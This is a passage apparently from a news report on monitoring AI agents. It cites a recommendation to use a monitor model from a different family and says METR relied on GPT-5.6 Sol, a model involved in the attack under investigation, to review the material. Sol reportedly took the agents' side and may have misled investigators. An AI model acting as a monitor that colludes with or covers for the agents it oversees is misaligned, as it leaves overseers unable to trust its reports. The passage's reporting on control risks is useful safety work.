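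Anderson also recommends that companies monitor agents with a different model, preferably from a different family, because a copy might go wrong in the same circumstances. METR didn't have that protection when it investigated the attack. It had too much material for people to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.
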